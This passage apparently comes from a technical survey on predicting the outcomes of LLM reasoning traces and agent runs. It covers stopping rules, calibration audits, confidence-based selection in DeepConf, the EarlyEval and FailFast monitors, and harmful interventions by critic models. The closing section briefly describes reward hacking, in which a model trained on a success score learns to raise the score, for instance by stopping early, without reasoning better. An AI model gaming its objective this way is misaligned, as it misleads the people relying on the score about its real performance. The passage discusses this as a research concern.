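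Anytime-valid rules provide a similar guarantee by tracking how much more probable the evidence so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. Among runs that succeed, this ratio starts at 1 and is not expected to rise, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore check it after every token. But nobody knows the true ratio for a reasoning trace, so the guarantee depends on how accurately it is estimated.

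Guarantees of both kinds can fail when the model changes. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) measured calibration at the moment of stopping. The audit covered 4,989 runs by ten models on 500 software tasks, and a predictor trained on other models scored each model's runs. Differences between models were usually small, but forecasts of success for gpt-5-mini were too high by about 14 percentage points, and forecasts of failure for claude-opus-4.6 were too high by about 11, even after a correction for how often each model succeeds. A cut-off that is safe for most models may therefore be unsafe for a new one, so an operator should test it on the new model before using it.

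### Scoring every forecast in a run

To find out whether forecasts are right throughout a run, an evaluator has to score every one. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification (2026)* reduces a run's confidence values to one number before scoring them, using the last value, the average or the minimum. This can reward dishonest forecasts. If a run's chance of success falls to 0.1 and then recovers to 0.9, an honest forecaster reports both numbers. When the run succeeds, a score based on the minimum counts only the 0.1.

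Raghu proposes the Trajectory Proper Score, which is a weighted average over all the forecasts F_1 to F_T:

TPS = w_1 · S(F_1, Y) + w_2 · S(F_2, Y) + … + w_T · S(F_T, Y).

The logarithmic version of S is the penalty used to train probes with its sign reversed, so a higher score is better. The weights are positive and fixed in advance. By default they decline steadily, so for three steps they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. With those weights, forecasts of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 score −0.48 if the run succeeds and −1.13 if it fails. The expected score is highest only when every forecast equals the continuation value at that step, so a forecaster can't raise the expected score by hiding a drop in that value.

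In one test, Gemma 4 31B stated its confidence during 201 customer service runs, nearly always as 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. These numbers scored far worse than forecasting the average success rate every time. Recalibrating them raised the score by 5.67, leaving them just 0.008 better than that baseline, and changed their AUROC by only 0.01. Recalibration removed the false certainty, but the numbers still gave hardly any information about which runs would succeed.

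### Choosing among many attempts

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, describe DeepConf, a system that uses token certainty to stop weak attempts while others continue. DeepConf averages certainty over the latest 2,048 tokens. It first lets the model finish 16 attempts and records the lowest average in each, then stops any later attempt whose average falls below a cutoff. The cautious version sets the cutoff at the level that about 90% of the first 16 attempts stayed above. The aggressive version uses the level that only about 10% stayed above, so it stops most new attempts. DeepConf takes a vote among the surviving attempts, giving more weight to the more confident ones, and stops sampling when one answer has 95% of the vote or the total reaches 512 attempts.

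| Model and competition | Vote among 512 | Cautious version (tokens saved) | Aggressive version (tokens saved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 81.4% (41%) | 86.4% (69%) |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 70.0% (24%) | 77.6% (64%) |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.2% (34%) | 80.2% (53%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.0% (56%) | 97.9% (85%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 93.0% (32%) | 92.0% (76%) |

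DeepConf compares each attempt only with others at the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems don't skew its judgments. Because it uses each attempt's lowest confidence, frequent checking doesn't inflate the number of attempts it stops. But the reduction in compute is relative to a very compute-heavy baseline that always generates 512 attempts. Part of the reduction comes from ending the vote early once the answers agree, which doesn't require judging any unfinished attempt. The method is also little help to someone who wants only a few attempts, because the first 16 must run to the end.

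Selecting attempts by the model's confidence does worst when the model is confidently wrong. When Fu and colleagues kept only the 10% of GPT-OSS-120B's finished HMMT attempts with the most confident endings, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 88.9%.

Agreement between attempts can also show that an answer is settled. *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex (2024)* groups attempts by their answers and computes the entropy of the group sizes, so certainty is highest when all attempts agree. If a reward model is available, its scores can measure certainty instead. A program can then compare certainty with a threshold to decide whether a problem needs more computation. Attempts can still agree on a wrong answer, just as a single attempt can settle on one.

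### A controller inside the reasoning loop

*State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden states to control a single attempt. After each sentence, the method summarises the model's hidden state in four numbers: its local structure, the size of its latest change, the direction of that change, and the model's uncertainty. A controller with only 582 parameters uses these numbers to select which earlier sentences the model should still see and to determine whether it should stop and answer.

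Across three models and 16 datasets, the method was more accurate than the average of the comparison methods, and it used 62.6% fewer tokens and 44.6% less time. But that average includes some very weak results. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 37.2% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which is worse than guessing and suggests a problem with the answer format. On the MATH benchmark, where step-by-step reasoning worked properly, the method scored 64.8% and step-by-step reasoning scored 64.2%. On the three quantitative datasets together, the method used only 6% fewer tokens than step-by-step reasoning, although it was about three times as fast. These results reflect both the stopping rule and the choice of what the model sees, so they don't test the stopping rule directly.

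### Predicting benchmark results

Developers test an agent on a benchmark to learn its score, not to rescue its runs. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore stops a run once either of two classifiers is confident enough of the outcome, and records the predicted outcome as the result. One classifier is trained to recognise success and the other to recognise failure, both using other agents' runs on the same tasks.

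With a threshold of 0.95 on 500 software tasks, EarlyEval stopped about 35% of runs and correctly predicted the outcome of about 95% of those. This saved 26% of the agents' steps and changed each agent's measured success rate by 1.1 percentage points on average. A threshold of 0.75 saved 63% of the steps, but the average error rose to 4.1 points. Predictions were less reliable when the training data had no runs with the software an agent was built on. In such cases, the success classifier was right only 69% of the time on command-line tasks with a threshold of 0.85.

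Task difficulty is legitimate information for this purpose, and EarlyEval seems to rely on it heavily, since Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that EarlyEval could hardly distinguish between runs at the same task early on. It may therefore underrate an agent that solves tasks other agents fail. Some results suggest this. With a version that predicted only failures, agents lost 2.0 points on average on command-line tasks, while two of the three best agents lost 3.6 and 4.6. This isn't conclusive, because strong agents also have more successes to lose. But the risk matters because developers often run a benchmark to find out whether a new agent can do what earlier ones couldn't.

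### Abandoning and restarting an agent

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, actually stop runs that are predicted to fail. Their monitor, FailFast, is a 0.6-billion-parameter model that reads the task and the agent's latest eight steps. To limit false alarms, it raises no alarm during the first 20 steps and then requires several votes for failure. They set the thresholds to meet a chosen rate of false alarms over the whole run. With a target of 5%, FailFast saved 14.6% to 20.4% of the tokens across four agents. For Qwen3.6-27B it saved 20.4%, compared with 11.4% for a rule based only on the number of steps.

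They then tested whether restarting helps, using a looser target of 25% for Qwen3.6-27B.

| Method | Tasks solved | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Finish every run | 66.6% | none |
| Restart from scratch after an alarm | 66.8% | 18.2% |
| Restart with the earlier code edits available | 71.8% | 43.8% |

The alarms stopped 38.8% of runs, and the reported precision implies that about 41% of those would have succeeded. Restarting them from scratch solved almost exactly as many. A stopped run would therefore have been about as likely to succeed if it had continued as a fresh attempt at the same task, so at this setting the monitor was mostly detecting hard tasks. Restarting worked somewhat better for the weaker Qwen3.5-9B, raising its success rate from 48.2% to 50.8% at a 10% target, which fits the earlier finding that weaker agents' failures are easier to detect.

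The gain in the last row comes from keeping the stopped run's edits. The new run doesn't see the earlier reasoning, but it can inspect those edits and apply or discard them. Of the runs that FailFast had stopped by mistake, 27.5% failed after a restart from scratch, but only 8.8% failed when the edits were available. Whether the gain is worth 44% more tokens depends on what else the operator could do with them.

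### Abandoning runs on a fixed budget

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared abandoning runs with a simpler use of forecasts, choosing which tasks to attempt. They replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget. At each turn, a policy picks an unsolved task, draws one of that task's recorded runs at random, and deducts the tokens that run used from the budget. The aim is to solve as many tasks as possible.

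Two models each made ten attempts at each of 500 tasks. With a budget of 2 million tokens, one of them solved 53 tasks when it took them in turn. It solved about 167 when the tasks were ranked by the other model's success rate per token, close to the 173 it solved under a policy given the true success rates. None of these policies requires looking at a run in progress.

For the other model, they added a monitor that could abandon a run after five turns. Using the monitor alone led to 17 to 49 fewer solved tasks than choosing tasks well, and no more than taking them in turn. Adding it to good task choice reduced the total by 0.6 to 4.2 tasks, which could be due to chance. In simulations of better monitors, abandoning runs helped only once within-task AUROC reached about 0.93 with a budget of 5 million tokens, or 0.84 with 10 million. Real monitors reach 0.50 to 0.55 at this stage.

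The required AUROC probably falls with a larger budget because a small budget goes entirely to easy tasks, where few runs fail. On the Qwen3-Coder-480B data, even a perfect monitor made no difference with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens and helped only at 25 million.

These thresholds aren't universal. The replay gave its policies each task's average cost and, in the best versions, another model's results on the same tasks, information an operator won't have for new tasks. It also allowed only one decision, at turn five, while FailFast waits for at least 20 steps. An operator with only one task can't move the effort to another. Still, anyone who proposes to save tokens by abandoning runs should show that it works better than choosing tasks more carefully.

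### When an accurate warning does harm

An operator can also try to correct a run without stopping it. In *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), a small critic model predicted failure at each step with a pooled AUROC of 0.94. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, undoing actions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38%. GLM-4.7 stayed at 70%, and Qwen-3-8B fell from 57% to about 54%.

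Let p be the agent's failure rate without intervention, r the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

p · r − (1 − p) · d,

so intervention helps only if p > d/(r + d). In a pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which gives a threshold of 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the formula predicts a gain of between 4 and 5 points. In the full test, the warning raised success by 2.8 points.

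Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these rates on 50 to 100 tasks before using an intervention. This is sensible, but the formula adds less than it seems to, because its condition holds exactly when the success rate goes up. The pilot therefore only measures the intervention's effect, and in a pilot of 50 tasks, a gain of 4 percentage points is only two tasks. Some of the changes counted in r and d would also occur if the same agent ran twice without the intervention.

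Better prediction wouldn't have solved the problem. On HotPotQA, intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would have raised success by 4 to 8 points, while running the agent twice and always choosing the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11. Qwen-3-8B did worse with intervention than without it at all six critic thresholds tested.

Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps. The critic would undo an agent's action just as the agent was about to give the right answer. The agent would then conclude that the answer was wrong and start an unnecessary search, and the critic would often intervene again. Waiting until after step 5 avoided much of the harm, and for Qwen-3-8B it worked about as well as using the critic's best threshold.

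Corrections from a stronger model can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues tested a system in which Claude Sonnet 4 gives an agent feedback during its run. The feedback raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 48.2% to 52.4% but lowered Qwen3.6-27B's from 66.6% to 63.4%.

### How acting on a score changes the traces

Researchers usually fit a score to traces that nobody interfered with. Once an operator acts on the score, the traces change, and the score may no longer predict outcomes as it did before.

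The simplest change is that some outcomes are never observed. If the operator stops every run with a low forecast, nobody learns which of them would have succeeded, so false alarms can't be identified. Raghu extends the Trajectory Proper Score to runs that reach a fixed step limit, but the method assumes that the limit doesn't depend on how the run is going. Stopping runs because they look bad violates this assumption. An operator can get around the problem by letting a random sample of flagged runs finish.

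When an operator picks the attempt with the highest forecast, that forecast also tends to be too high. Suppose eight attempts all have a true value of 0.5, and the forecasts have random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest forecast will average 0.64, because it is the one with the most positive error.

If the system uses the score to guide the reasoning, later parts of the trace will differ from those the score was fitted to. *ThinkRouter (2026)* uses a model's confidence to switch between reasoning in words and a form of reasoning that doesn't commit to single tokens. Compared with using only the second form, switching made traces shorter and increased the share of low-confidence steps, especially in traces that ended in wrong answers. Accuracy improved, but a stopping rule fitted to the old confidence levels or lengths would need refitting. Gong and colleagues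 found that their controller led models through a wider range of internal states than fixed reasoning formats did.

Training on a score is riskier, because the model can learn to raise the score without reasoning better. If longer traces fail more often, a reward for predicted success may teach the model to stop early whether or not it has finished. Steering has the same weakness. When He and colleagues pushed hidden states towards higher scores, a high score was no longer independent evidence that the attempt was going well. Even ordinary training can reverse the relation between a score and success, as when Furuya and Tanimura's fine-tuned model became slightly more accurate while its StALT score fell. Anyone who optimises a score therefore needs to check the results against real outcomes, using new traces from the changed model.
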